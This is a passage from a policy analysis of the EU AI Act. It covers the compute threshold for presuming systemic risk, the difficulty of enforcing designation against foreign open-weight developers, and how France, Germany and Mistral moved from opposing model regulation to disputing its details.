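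The Commission could respond by designating such a model, but it would have to argue that the model was equivalent to the most advanced ones, which would be easier if the gap between them was small. It could also give more weight to performance on dangerous tasks than to average scores. Either way, it would have to act before release or very soon after to achieve much.

Designation can also be hard to enforce abroad. Suppose a Chinese developer that sells nothing in Europe publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and does not report it. The Commission can ask for information, evaluate the model and eventually impose a fine, but the developer may ignore all of this, and Europeans will continue to download the weights from elsewhere. Mistral would have to comply with the same rules. Strict enforcement could therefore burden Mistral, whose interests France wanted to protect in 2023, more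 than its Chinese competitors, without making Europeans much safer from those competitors' models.

This means that the Act cannot control the spread of open-weight models by itself, but it does not justify exempting Mistral. A dangerous model from Paris would still be dangerous if similar ones existed in Beijing or Hangzhou, and European regulators can at least influence the one from Paris. The Act's more realistic aims are to make developers within its reach test their models properly and to give the AI Office early knowledge of upcoming models so that others can prepare.

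The open-source exemption, which waives paperwork for models in the lower tier, has caused fewer problems than the threshold. More documentation would not have narrowed the gap between open and closed models or made it possible to recall released weights.

### What France, Germany and Mistral want now

Those who opposed regulating models in 2023 now dispute the details rather than the principle. By asking for a higher compute threshold in July 2025, France and Germany in effect accepted an upper tier with binding duties, which their 2023 non-paper had rejected.

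If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, Mistral Large 2 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and neither would any Chinese open-weight model trained with 2 or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two governments' request therefore conflicts with a concern about dangerous foreign models, unless the Commission becomes much more willing to designate models individually.

France and Germany later focused on the rules for applications. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, they called for a 12-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems. The digital omnibus delayed the rules for most of those systems by 16 months. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects the written comments that 21 governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, sent on a draft of the omnibus in February 2026. The final law left the duties for models in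 place.

Mistral's position has shifted in the same direction. In 2023 Arthur Mensch compared regulating models to regulating a programming language. In 2025 Mistral asked for a delay, called the Act workable and signed every chapter of the Code, which requires testing for catastrophic risks. It has good commercial reasons to remain a signatory, since the banks, armies and ministries that buy from a European supplier tend to want one that complies with European law. Compliance has become a selling point that a Chinese laboratory outside the Code cannot easily match.
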